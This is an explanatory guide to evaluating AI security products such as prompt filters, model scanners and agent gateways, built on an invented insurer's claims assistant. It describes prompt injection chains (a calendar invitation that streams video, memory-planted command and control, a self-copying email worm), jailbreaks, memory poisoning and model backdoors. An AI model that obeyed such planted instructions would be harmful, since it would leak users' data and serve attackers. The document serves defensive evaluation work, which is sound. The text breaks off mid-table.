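# Evaluating security tools against machine-learning threats

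## What these security products are and what an evaluation must answer

Security products that involve machine learning fall into two groups. Some protect a system that runs on a trained model, such as a filter that screens what people send to a chatbot or a scanner that checks a downloaded model file before anyone loads it. Others use a trained model to protect other systems, such as a malware detector trained on earlier programs to classify new ones. The two groups need different tests, which a company that owns both kinds of product may not notice.

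NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction in the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, a guide for organisations adopting AI. One focus area is securing the components of AI systems, and another is using AI for cyber defence. A third deals with attackers who use AI, and products from either group may help there. NIST shows the areas as overlapping circles, and some products do belong to both groups.

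The prompt filter is the clearest case. It protects a language model by inspecting text on its way in or out, but many prompt filters are themselves language models that a vendor has trained to label text as harmful or harmless. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on such systems, warns that these detectors are open to attack and may fail together with the models they monitor. This could happen if a request uses an unusual encoding that neither the chatbot's safety training nor the filter's training covered. Some filters only match keywords or measure how improbable a text is, and these have different blind spots. An evaluator therefore has to ask both which attacks on the chatbot the filter stops and what it takes to fool the filter.

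### The threats

Evasion means altering an input so that a machine-learning model misjudges it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had doctored. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and had not used any of the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

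Poisoning is tampering with training data, stored memory or retrieved documents to change a model's later behaviour. In one incident, someone uploaded near-copies of a ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform so that classifiers learning from those uploads would mislabel the family. The NIST glossary, however, places poisoning at the training stage, and the taxonomy classifies a poisoned document in a chatbot's knowledge base as prompt injection. A vendor who promises "poisoning protection" could therefore mean protection against tampered training data or against poisoned documents, which require quite different products.

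Two threats concern secrets inside the model. In model theft, which the taxonomy calls model extraction, someone who can only send queries to a model recovers its design or parameters. Carlini and colleagues partly did this to commercial language models, working out the size of a hidden layer and recovering one layer of weights, up to symmetries. Vassilev and colleagues point out that theft is often a step towards stronger attacks, which an attacker can prepare once they know the model. The second threat is the extraction of private training data that the model memorised. Given the opening words of a passage about a person, a language model will sometimes complete it with that person's real email address or phone number. This is different from a chatbot revealing the contents of a customer database it can access, and a product that prevents one leak may do nothing about the other.

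Prompt injection places instructions in content that a language model reads, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions rather than those of the user or operator. It works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. In their example of indirect prompt injection, a third party sends the victim an email containing hidden instructions. When the victim's AI-equipped mail program reads the email, the instructions make it forward other emails to the attacker.

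A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or told it to refuse. In one of the simplest examples, the user writes a forbidden request in base64, a way of encoding data as plain characters, and the model decodes it and complies. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in indirect prompt injection, so a company that trusts all its staff may worry little about jailbreaks and a great deal about injection.

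A malicious model file contains tampered weights or code that runs when a program loads the file. For example, an engineer might open a model downloaded from a public hub and trigger a hidden script that copies the passwords on the machine. The taxonomy has no separate class for this threat, partly because Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional software attacks to conventional security catalogues. They treat tampered models as a supply-chain problem and note that ordinary vulnerability scanning of model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but that finding harmful behaviour trained into the weights requires new methods. Such behaviour can survive further training by the company that downloads the model.

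### Product families

Vendors' labels overlap badly, so it is safer to sort products by what they can inspect and what they can do about it.

| Family | What it inspects | What it can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filters and AI firewalls | Text going into and out of a language model | Block, redact or flag | The model file; any action that bypasses the filter |
| Agent gateways and identity controls | Tool calls, credentials, permissions | Refuse a call, narrow a permission, revoke a credential | Whether a permitted call serves the user or an attacker |
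| Model scanners | Model files before loading | Reject or quarantine a file | Live traffic; as a rule, behaviour trained into the weights |
| Red-teaming tools | A system's responses to attacks that the tool sends | Report weaknesses | Real attacks, since these tools block nothing |
| Inventory and posture tools | Which models run where, and with what settings | List assets, report risky settings | The content of individual requests |
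| Machine-learning detectors | Files, network traffic, logins, payments | Alert, quarantine or block | Attacks that leave no trace in the data they monitor |

An agent, in the second row, is a language model connected to software tools that it can call by itself. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates retrieval tools, which fetch information, from execution tools, which change something, such as by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. A gateway between the agent and its tools can enforce a rule that this agent may not email strangers, without having to recognise a malicious sentence. This fits the suggestion by Vassilev and colleagues to design systems on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious input will produce malicious output.

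Red-teaming tools differ from the other product families because an evaluator may use them to test the rest. Garak and PyRIT, both open source, help developers find which attacks work on a model. These tools need evaluation too, because one with outdated attacks will make a weak system look secure.

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes free security guidance, lists firewalls for large language models ("LLM firewalls"), "AI security posture management" and "guardrails" as innovations in its *Solutions Reference Guide Q2_Q3’25* (2025). These categories overlap, because a guardrail is any control outside the model that checks its inputs, outputs or actions, and an LLM firewall is one kind. The product directory in OWASP's *AI Security Landscape*, which has 238 commercial entries and 40 open-source ones, shows what a buyer usually gets to read. Its entry for Radware's LLM Firewall describes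 real-time inspection of prompts to block prompt injection, data exfiltration and other risks. This is a coverage claim, a statement that a product acts on a given threat to a given asset. It does not show how often the blocking works, and OWASP does not endorse the products it lists.

### The insurer's assistant

In this example, an insurer is about to buy security products. The insurer and all its numbers are invented. Its claims assistant reads 200,000 outside documents and messages a month, and can query customer records and send email. The assistant runs on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and the insurer got its copy from a public hub. Staff laptops run a machine-learning malware detector.

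Kim and colleagues grade agents on seven dimensions, including how much the agent relies on outside data, how sensitive its access is and what actions it can take. More flexibility on any dimension generally gives attackers more opportunities. The assistant is at the most flexible end for outside data, because anyone who files a claim can give it text to read, and for actions, because it can send email. It is in the middle for access to sensitive data, because it reaches one known store of customer records rather than whatever it comes across.

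Together, those settings make the email-forwarding attack possible. The instructions come from a stranger, the records contain data worth stealing, and the email tool can send it out. The stranger needs no account with the insurer or contact with its staff. Kim and colleagues call this kind of outside attacker the most constrained of those they consider, and also highly realistic.

Because the base model's weights are open, an attacker has no reason to steal them. But he can download the same model and practice attacks on his own machine for as long as he likes, with full knowledge of its parameters.

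The insurer has three products under review:

- a prompt filter, which would screen incoming documents and messages and the assistant's replies
- a model scanner, which would check the model file now and again at each new version
- the malware detector already on the laptops, whose licence is up for renewal

The detector has nothing to do with the assistant, except that staff sometimes open the same attachments.

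### Detection, false alarms, success and residual risk

Suppose the insurer tries the prompt filter on 1,100 messages, of which 100 are attacks.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack messages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that the product catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags or blocks, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Each rate uses only its own row, so neither means much alone. For example, a filter that blocked every message would have a perfect detection rate. Neither rate gives the chance that a blocked message is an attack, which also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are attacks.

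Both figures also measure only the filter, whereas the insurer cares about what the assistant does next. Suppose the assistant ignores six of the ten attacks that get through and obeys four. The attack success rate is then 4% of attempts. But suppose the 100 test messages were five wordings for each of 20 goals, such as emailing a customer's file to an outside address, and the four successes were for four different goals. The attack success rate by goal is then 4 of 20, or 20%. Both rates are correct, and a vendor will prefer to publish the 4%, but the 20% is closer to the success rate of an attacker who can keep sending messages.

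Without the filter, the assistant might have obeyed only six of the 100 messages, because the model refuses most crude attacks unaided. In that case, only two of the 90 attacks the filter caught would have succeeded, and the filter also blocked 20 harmless messages. To find out how many attacks the product prevented, evaluators must run the same test again without it, because the detection rate includes attacks the model would have refused anyway.

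A table of this kind doesn't show residual risk, which is the risk that remains after a control is in place. Vassilev and colleagues use "risk" to mean a combination of how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. With the same filter and the same test results, four obeyed messages are a nuisance if the assistant can only draft replies for a human to read, but a reportable data breach if it can send customer files by itself.

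The NIST glossary defines neither attack success rate nor residual risk, so a buyer should ask for the counts behind any percentage. Research results are also routinely impossible to compare, according to Vassilev and colleagues, because papers use different assumptions and methods.

### Five questions, in order

An evaluation has to establish what the product covers, where it acts, how well it withstands attack, where it fits and what problems it shifts elsewhere. Answering these questions in order avoids wasted work, such as running a laborious attack test on a scanner for a threat it was never meant to catch. But a good answer to one question is very little evidence of a good answer to the next.

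The filter's vendor may truthfully claim that the product covers prompt injection. But if the insurer connects it to the message box while the assistant fetches attached PDFs by another route, an instruction hidden in a PDF bypasses the filter and the attack still works. To judge coverage, the insurer needs to know where the product acts along the attack chain, the ordered stages from first access to final harm.

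So the insurer routes the attachments through the filter as well. The filter is now in the right place, but its 90% in the trial came from a static test, which uses a fixed set of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes tactics in response to the defence, and results can fall sharply. Tramèr and colleagues, whose work Vassilev and colleagues cite as a model of method, got past 13 existing defences against evasion by designing attacks for each one. The malware detector's results may not hold either, because attackers can alter a file and try again.

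A filter that survived that could still be wrong for this company. At a 2% false-positive rate and 200,000 items a month, it would hold up roughly 4,000 genuine claims and messages each month, and somebody would have to read them. The insurer also has to choose whether the filter, when it breaks down or times out, should fail open and let unscreened documents reach the assistant, or fail closed and stop claims. A bank with fewer messages and a large review team might accept the same product.

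A control can also create shifted risk, which rises in one place because the control lowered it in another. If the filter runs on its vendor's servers, every claim form leaves the company, including medical details, and a second firm holds data worth stealing. The scanner can change engineers' habits. After a few months of clean results, they may stop checking who published the model, although a clean scan does not rule out a backdoor in the weights. Testing either product by itself would not reveal these changes. The insurer would have to read the vendor's data-retention terms and watch what its own engineers do after a clean scan.

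## Stating the threat model and checking what a product covers

The insurer can't check what its prompt filter covers until it has written down what it is protecting and from whom. "Protection against prompt injection" is too vague, because a vendor could claim that nearly any test result is consistent with it. A threat model is precise enough when two testers who read it separately would run much the same test and agree on whether the attack succeeded.

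### What to write down

The threat model has to name the asset and the attacker's goal, access to the system, knowledge of the defence, number of tries and budget. NIST's November draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. But a general taxonomy can't supply the numbers, so the insurer has to choose them. The insurer's entries for two attackers are below, and all the figures are invented.

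| Entry | Stranger who attacks the claims assistant | Malware author who attacks staff laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Customer records | The laptops and the passwords on them |
| Goal | The assistant emails one customer's file to an outside address | A malicious attachment runs without an alert |
| Access | Full weights of the base model; outputs only from the live assistant | Outputs only, from a copy of the detector that he bought |
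| Knowledge of the defence | Knows that a filter exists, not which one | Knows the product and its version |
| Tries | 500 messages in a month | 1,000 files on his own copy, five on the insurer |
| Budget | $2,000 and ten working days | $5,000 and twenty working days |

The goal must be something a tester can check. "Leak customer data" invites an argument about what counts as a leak, whereas anyone can look in the outside mailbox and see whether the file arrived. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, put this formally for prompt injection. The attacker looks for the text *x* that makes this probability as large as possible:

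Pr[Judge(*R*, *O*) = true]

*R* is the model's response to an input that contains *x*, *O* is the attacker's objective, and Judge is a fixed yes-or-no test of whether *R* meets *O* and breaks the system's rules. The formula gives a probability because a language model can answer the same input differently each time. The insurer should therefore run each attack more than once and choose the judge before the test starts.

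Access comes in three broad levels. An attacker with the full model has its weights and can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would affect the output. If he sees only scores, he learns how confident the model is, so he can tell whether a failed attempt brought him closer. If he sees only outputs, he gets just the final answer, such as "blocked". An attacker's level of access can differ between parts of one system. The stranger has the weights of the insurer's base model, but he learns about the filter only if a blocked message produces a reply he can recognise.

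A vendor who reports "black-box testing" tells the insurer little about the assumed attacker, because researchers define the term differently. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) collected definitions of "white-box" and "black-box" from published papers and found that they conflict. The papers disagree on whether a white-box attacker knows the training data. A black-box attacker has no substitute data under one definition, but starts with trained models for the same task under another.

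Damianakis and Psounis assume that the attacker knows what kind of system he faces, such as a chatbot or an agent, but not the exact wording of its instructions. That assumption suits a stranger submitting a claim form, but the insurer would need a separate threat model for a former employee who had helped write those instructions.

The verdict on a product can depend on how many tries the attacker gets. Damianakis and Psounis gathered 444,498 distinct attack instructions from 20 public datasets. In the two competitions for which they give a success rate, about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective. Suppose that each message to the insurer has an independent 2% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in *k* tries is then 1 − 0.98^*k*, or 64% after 50 messages and more than 99.9% after 500. Real tries aren't independent, because poor attackers repeat failed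 ideas and good ones learn from them. Even so, a filter that lets 2% of attacks succeed is a weak defence against the stranger in the table.

Researchers rarely state a budget. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found 88 on attacks against machine learning. Only three gave a cost in money, and none priced human effort. Papers usually count queries to the model, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. A criminal who pays for labour might prefer the third-placed team's approach, which is why the insurer's budget includes working days.

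### How strong an attacker to assume

A tester could assume the most capable attacker, reasoning that a defence that survives the worst case will survive the rest. There is good reason to do this. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven. Some defences had only made gradients useless to the standard attacks. They looked robust because those attacks failed, but an attacker who searched differently could still fool the models.

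Apruzzese and colleagues think that this research has lost sight of the people who attack real systems. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a model. In their phishing study, most of the pages that left the commercial detector uncertain were simply unlike anything in its training data. They also describe Facebook's spam detection, whose four layers mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers stop large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning helps most. Fooling one model in a laboratory therefore doesn't show that an attack would get past the whole system.

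*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) takes the argument further. It reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a list maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and finds that many involved no malice or no real harm. In some cases academics had attacked a production system to show that it was possible, and it was unclear who else would want to. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the argument for network intrusion detectors in particular. It argues that outsiders have no access to the model's gradients, normally can't query the detector, and can't freely alter the properties of network traffic because those properties constrain one another. The more practical attack, it argues, is a blind change that requires no knowledge of the model.

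This evidence is weaker than it looks because an altered file contains no record of how someone altered it. Apruzzese and colleagues ended their talk on whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their phishing sample also consisted of pages on which the detector was uncertain, so it would have missed any adversarial page made well enough for the detector to classify it confidently as harmless.

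An attacker can also run a similar search without gradients, though with less guidance about where to look. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) includes an attacker who tries random changes to a file, keeps whichever works best and repeats. "Real attackers don't compute gradients" is therefore a claim about what attackers find worth the effort, and the effort required can change.

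Some evidence suggests that attackers are changing. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. The share of attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. The ratings are Anthropic's own, and the sample includes only people it caught and could study in detail. The findings don't show that any attackers computed gradients, but they are a reason to be wary of leaving a technique out of a threat model because it takes expertise.

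So the insurer should fix the attacker's access, tries and budget in its threat model, and let the testers use any method within those limits, whether or not it uses gradients. For the claims assistant, that includes gradient attacks on the downloaded model, because the weights are free and only the computing time costs money. For the laptops, the testers should try cheap alterations to known malware first, then a longer search within the budget. Apruzzese and colleagues are right that a defence which stops only limited attackers is still worth having, since most attackers are limited, but the insurer needs to know whether that is the kind it is buying.

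### What the catalogues count

Vendors usually state a product's coverage against a public catalogue of threats. Damianakis and Psounis write that NIST's taxonomy, MITRE's ATLAS and OWASP's lists each classify attacks by a different criterion and share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection. Coverage percentages based on different catalogues therefore can't be compared.

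ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It follows the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. In ATLAS, tactics are an attacker's intermediate goals, such as initial access, and techniques are ways of achieving them, such as prompt injection. ATLAS also includes mitigations and case studies.

The ATLAS catalogue grows quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics and 66 techniques for version 5.0.0 in autumn 2025, and 16 tactics and 84 techniques for version 5.1.0 that November. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists a version 5.4.0 from February 2026, but that is unlikely to be current, because *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes further updates in April and a move to monthly releases. Cunningham and Dotter credit one collaborative project with more than 45 new techniques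 and sub-techniques.

A coverage figure without a version number is therefore close to meaningless. Suppose a vendor had matched its product to 60 of the 66 techniques in version 5.0.0, or 91%. The same 60 techniques would give 71% for version 5.1.0, even though the product had not changed.

A raw count also gives every technique the same weight. MITRE now grades techniques by maturity, and the grade "Feasible" means only that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The insurer can use the maturity filter on the ATLAS website to separate emerging threats from mature ones, but the filter doesn't show how often an attack occurs or what it costs the victim. The insurer also needs ATT&CK for most ordinary intrusions, because someone who breaks into the assistant's server with a stolen password doesn't need to fool the model. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK had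 227 techniques for enterprise systems in October 2026.

OWASP's lists are shorter because they include only the highest-priority risks. The best known covers ten risks for applications that use language models, and prompt injection has come first in every edition since 2023. A second top ten covers agents. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, also use a third, for agent skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities, but they note that OWASP still treats this list as an incubator project. "Ten out of ten" on any of these lists means that a vendor offers something under each of ten broad headings. It doesn't show whether the vendor covers lower-ranked risks. The laptops' malware detector falls outside the lists because it is neither a language-model application nor an agent.

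*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella et al., 2025), a framework from MITRE, starts from the defender's side. It divides a system into its environment, software platform, model and data, and links threats to security controls from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53. Every risk needs treatment in at least one part, and the guidance for a single control often differs between parts. For example, scanning the insurer's model file concerns the model, while deciding who may replace that file on the server concerns the environment. SAFE-AI covers many but not all ATLAS techniques, and leaves out fairness, explainability and reliability. It helps an assessor choose controls and question the people who run them, but a vendor who claims to "support SAFE-AI" may be supplying only a small part of one control.

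The AI Defense Matrix is the most useful of the four for comparing products. It is a grid of 48 cells that pairs eight classes of asset, such as models, agent identities and the data a model handles while running, with the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover). Its maintainers keep a catalogue of products that defend AI systems, which listed 239 at the time of writing. Each match between a product and a cell is one coverage claim.

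Nearly half of the products claim to cover the same cell, protecting data at runtime, which includes prompts, retrieved documents and stored memory. The insurer's prompt filter belongs there. More than a quarter of the cells are empty. Only 16 products claim to cover a single cell, so about 93% claim at least two.

Nine products claim some ability to respond to an attack on an AI asset, and two claim to help with recovery. The maintainers looked specifically for more, but mostly found announcements, promised features and general recovery tools with an AI label. They say this is because response and recovery depend more on people than on technology. So an empty cell doesn't necessarily call for a product. For example, if a planted instruction has altered the assistant's stored notes, someone at the insurer has to know which notes to delete.

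Published research also has gaps. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers into a grid of seven layers and four time spans. The layers run from the underlying model through memory and tools to governance. The first three time spans cover attacks that take effect within one call to the model, within one session or across sessions, and the fourth covers attacks that sit deeper, such as a backdoor in the weights. Seven of the 28 cells had no defence, and three of those seven had documented attacks.

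Chu's counts are rough. Only 18 of the papers were about defences, one person did all the sorting, and Chu doesn't claim that any cell count is accurate to better than one paper, so an "empty" cell might contain something. Chu calls the map an upper bound on published defences, not an inventory of what companies have deployed. But the search could easily have missed some published defences, which would make cells look empty when they aren't.

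None of the benchmarks in the survey measured attacks that build up across sessions or are embedded in a model's weights. In MINJA, one such attack that Chu cites, an attacker who could only send queries planted false entries in an agent's memory with a 98.2% success rate. If a vendor claims to stop such attacks, the insurer won't find a score for this on any benchmark in the survey and will have to ask how the vendor tested it.

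### How coverage grows on paper

A vendor can easily enlarge a coverage claim by matching a product to tactics instead of techniques. Lakera describes its prompt filter, Guard, as relevant for all 14 ATLAS tactics. (The page predates the current total of 16 or more.) Lakera reasons that prompt injection gives an attacker a way in, and that data leaks, unauthorised access and other harm can follow, so stopping it early helps against what comes later. That is a fair point about security, and "relevant for" is a weaker claim than "stops".

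A claim to cover ATLAS tactics is still easy to misread. If one relevant technique is enough to count a whole tactic as covered, a narrow product can claim many of them. Lakera's own summary of ATLAS has 56 technique entries under the 14 tactics, and prompt injection accounts for four, one each under initial access, persistence, privilege escalation and defence evasion. Lakera Guard may help with other techniques, since Lakera also lists detectors for data loss, phishing and other threats. But the reconnaissance tactic includes reading the victim's published research, which a prompt filter can't detect.

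A coverage figure also depends on which threats are counted and how finely they are divided. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and they acknowledge that the 55 partly reflects how finely they divided the threats. They count prompt injection and indirect prompt injection separately, although for insurance purposes the two almost always occur together. A security vendor could divide threats the same way so that one good feature counts as covering several, or it could leave out threats it can't handle by calling them out of scope.

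Leung and colleagues recorded a risk as covered when an insurer's public product description named it, even though the contract might be narrower. They chose this rule because anyone can check a public page, whereas contracts are generally private. They call the result an upper bound and warn that a stricter rule would give substantially fewer covered risks. Security vendors who publish coverage maps could usefully include the same warning.

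A comparison also tends to favour whoever designed it. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) include a table comparing Cisco's own framework with ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy, OWASP's lists and other industry guidance on seven criteria. Cisco's framework gets "Yes" on all seven, while none of the others gets more than one. They openly present the table as their own assessment, and they chose the criteria because attackers combine harmful content with technical exploits, and guidance that treats these separately can miss the combination.

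But four of the seven rows, on content safety, lifecycle, multiple agents and multiple kinds of media, correspond to principles on which Cisco designed its framework, so its "Yes" entries there are unsurprising. One entry for a competitor is also open to dispute. The table, from December 2025, gives ATLAS a "No" for multiple agents and tools, although MITRE had already announced new techniques for agentic AI that autumn. Perhaps those techniques dealt with single agents and Cisco required more, but "Partial" would have been easier to defend. The table also compares ways of classifying threats, so Cisco's seven "Yes" entries aren't evidence about its products, and Chang and colleagues didn't present them as such.

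### Grading the claims

The remedy is to start with the threats listed in the threat model, then grade the evidence that the product covers each one. Four grades are enough. A threat is *claimed* if the vendor names it in a brochure or a coverage map. It is *documented* if technical material explains what the product inspects, what it does when it finds an attack, and which settings this requires. It is *tested on fixed attacks* if someone has run a static test against a stated version and published the counts. It is *tested adaptively* if someone has done the same with an adaptive test and a stated number of tries.

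Here is how the insurer's prompt filter might perform against ten realistic threats to the claims assistant. The grades are invented.

| Threat to the claims assistant | Best evidence for the filter |
|---|---|
| Instructions in the body of an incoming email | Tested adaptively |
| Jailbreak typed into the message box | Tested adaptively |
| Instructions in the text of an attached PDF | Tested on fixed attacks |
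| Customer details in a reply to the wrong person | Tested on fixed attacks |
| Instructions in an unusual encoding | Documented |
| Extraction of the assistant's own instructions | Documented |
| Instructions inside a photograph of damage | Claimed |
| Instructions saved in a claim file that act weeks later | Claimed |
| Misuse of the email tool through a permitted call | None |
| Malicious code or a backdoor in the model file | None |

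The vendor claims to cover eight of the ten threats. Six of these claims are documented, four have been tested, and two have had an adaptive test. Coverage is therefore 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%, depending on whether the insurer counts claims, documentation, tests or adaptive tests. The vendor could also report 100% without making any new claims, by declaring the other two threats out of scope and counting eight claims out of eight.

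These grades rate the strength of the evidence about a product, not how well the product performs. A filter that failed badly in an adaptive test would still earn the top grade, so the insurer has to write the test result and the number of tries beside the grade. A bad result from a serious test is more useful than an untested claim, because the insurer can plan around a known weakness.

The ten rows also shouldn't be treated as equal. Misuse of the email tool is how a customer's file would leave the company, and the filter's vendor doesn't claim to stop it. Even if the filter earned the top grade on every threat its vendor claims to cover, the insurer would still need to limit whom the assistant may email. The model file needs the scanner, which should have its own list of threats and grades.

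## Finding where in an attack a product acts

An evaluator can find gaps like the unguarded email tool by listing the steps of an attack and marking which ones each product could interrupt.

Security teams have done this for ordinary intrusions since about 2011, when Lockheed Martin, a US defence company, introduced its cyber kill chain. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (reposted in 2020), took the term from US military doctrine on finding and engaging targets. In their kill chain, an intruder researches a victim, builds a malicious file, delivers it, exploits a weakness to run it, installs a backdoor, sets up remote control and then acts on his objective, usually by stealing data. They argue that one working defence is enough to stop the intruder because he has to get through all seven phases.

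They also made a grid with a row for each phase and a column for each thing a defender might do, such as detect, deny or disrupt. In the exploitation row, an intrusion detector on the machine can detect the exploit, while a software patch denies it. Antivirus software appears in the rows for delivery and installation, so the insurer's malware detector belongs in those rows too. Hutchins and colleagues thought that vendors focused too much on brand-new exploits. An intruder who has one may still reuse old tools or servers in other phases, where a defender can catch him.

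MITRE's ATLAS tactics apply the same idea of intermediate goals to attacks on AI systems. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) propose a shorter chain for attacks that begin with a prompt. "Promptware" is their word for prompts that behave like malware. They think the usual comparison of prompt injection to SQL injection understates the danger, because SQL injection mostly harms a database, whereas an attacker who injects a prompt can use any tool or permission the application has.

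### The seven stages

One of their examples passes through five of the seven stages. An attacker sends someone a Google Calendar invitation whose title contains instructions for Google's assistant. The victim asks about his calendar, and the assistant reads the title. When he later types "thank you", the assistant opens a Zoom link and streams video of him to the attacker.

*Initial access* ends when the attacker's text is in the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it answers. A defender can inspect the text and its source, and check whether a person would notice the text. Attackers sometimes hide instructions in text the same color as the background, or in Unicode characters that many applications don't display. If the insurer's software extracts a paragraph that isn't visible on the PDF's page, the insurer has good reason to hold the document.

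Brodt and colleagues treat jailbreaking as *privilege escalation*, in which the attacker gains the ability to make the model do something it would normally refuse. In the calendar invitation, the attacker told the assistant that it was now a "hyperlink opening agent". A defender might observe role-play, orders to disregard earlier instructions, or several refusals followed by compliance. The stranger who attacks the insurer may not need this stage, because emailing claim files is already part of the assistant's job.

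In a promptware attack, *reconnaissance* comes after access. The injected prompt gets the model to identify the files, tools and stored data it can reach, whereas in Lockheed Martin's chain the attacker does the reconnaissance himself as the first stage. The insurer might see the assistant run a broad search of customer records while handling a claim for one cracked windscreen. An attacker who already knows the application can skip this stage, as the calendar attacker did.

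*Persistence* means that the instructions remain in effect after the first conversation. The calendar invitation stays in the calendar and takes effect whenever a question causes the assistant to retrieve it. A stronger form puts the instructions in the assistant's long-term memory, which the application adds to every later conversation. Both forms require writing the text to storage, and the insurer can log and inspect each write.

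*Command and control* lets the attacker send new instructions. It requires persistence and an application that fetches outside text. In an attack on ChatGPT in October 2024, a planted memory made ChatGPT keep a counter and get each new instruction from the GitHub page with the matching number. Repeated requests to one site, with a number that goes up each time, would stand out in a network log. The insurer's assistant can't browse the web, but it reads new mail, so a saved instruction might make it follow instructions in the stranger's next message.

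*Lateral movement* takes the attack to other applications, agents or people. The calendar attack moved from Google's assistant to Zoom. A research worm called Morris II made email assistants copy its text into outgoing mail, which then infected the recipients' assistants. A defender can compare replies with incoming messages and treat a long repeated passage as suspicious.

The last stage, the *action on the objective*, gives the defender the most definite evidence. The insurer can check which tool the assistant is calling, which file it is attaching and who will receive it.

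The model scanner does not act at any stage of this chain. It checks the model file before anyone loads it, and promptware manipulates the model only once it is running.

### The 36 cases

Brodt and colleagues applied their chain to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Their stage table has three cases with two stages, 11 with three, 13 with four, nine with five and none with six or seven. The table and the individual entries in their case list both give 22 cases with four or more stages, although they write "at least twenty-one" in the abstract and "at least fifteen" in the introduction. Fifteen is the number for 2025 and 2026 alone, so the introduction may still contain a count from that period.

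In those entries, the stages that matter most are initial access and a final action, which all 36 attacks include, and privilege escalation, which 33 include in some form. Persistence appears in 17 and lateral movement in 11. Only one has reconnaissance, and only two have command and control through prompts. Some other attackers gained remote control by getting the model to run ordinary malware. Once that malware is running, a network monitor or malware detector is more likely to notice the attack than any product that reads prompts.

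Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have become longer. None of the three cases from 2023 has four stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then. The rise after 2024, from 58% to 71%, would disappear if three of those 15 cases had been shorter.

They describe the cases as "prominent" but give no search method or rule for including them. Most are demonstrations by security researchers, who have an incentive to publish the most elaborate attack they can build. Products also gained memory and tools over these years, which made it possible to demonstrate longer attacks. So 22 of 36 is not an estimate of how often real attacks have four stages. The cases do show that such attacks work against products people use, which is enough reason for the insurer to plan for them.

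Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion addresses on the open web that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite Google's finding that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Attackers are evidently planting these instructions, but neither figure measures how far any of the attacks got.

*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports how far a large set of attack emails got. The defences detected 49.66% of the submissions after the agent had retrieved them. Another 46.80% got past detection, but the agent never called a tool. At most 3.5% reached a tool call, and 0.72% fully succeeded. An evaluator who counted every email that passed the detector as a successful attack would have overstated the success rate many times over. People wrote these emails for a test,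 so the figures don't describe attacks by criminals, but they include the failures that researchers usually leave out of their demonstrations.

### Placing products in the chain

Brodt and colleagues sort 21 classes of defence by the stage of an attack at which each acts and by three other properties. The *type* is prevention if the defence blocks a threat, mitigation if it makes an attack less likely to succeed, and remediation if it limits the harm after a compromise. The *layer* is where the defence sits: in the model, around its inputs and outputs, in the application's architecture, or outside the application. The *operating cost* covers lost usability and the effort of deployment and maintenance. Here is how they classify four defences that the insurer might consider.

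| Defence | Stage | Type | Layer | Loss of usability | Deployment effort | Maintenance effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Initial access; also persistence, command and control | Mitigation | Inputs and outputs | Low | Low | High |
| Least-privilege tool access | Lateral movement | Mitigation | Architecture | Medium | High | Medium |
| Sandbox for actions | Action on objective | Prevention | External | High | High | Low |
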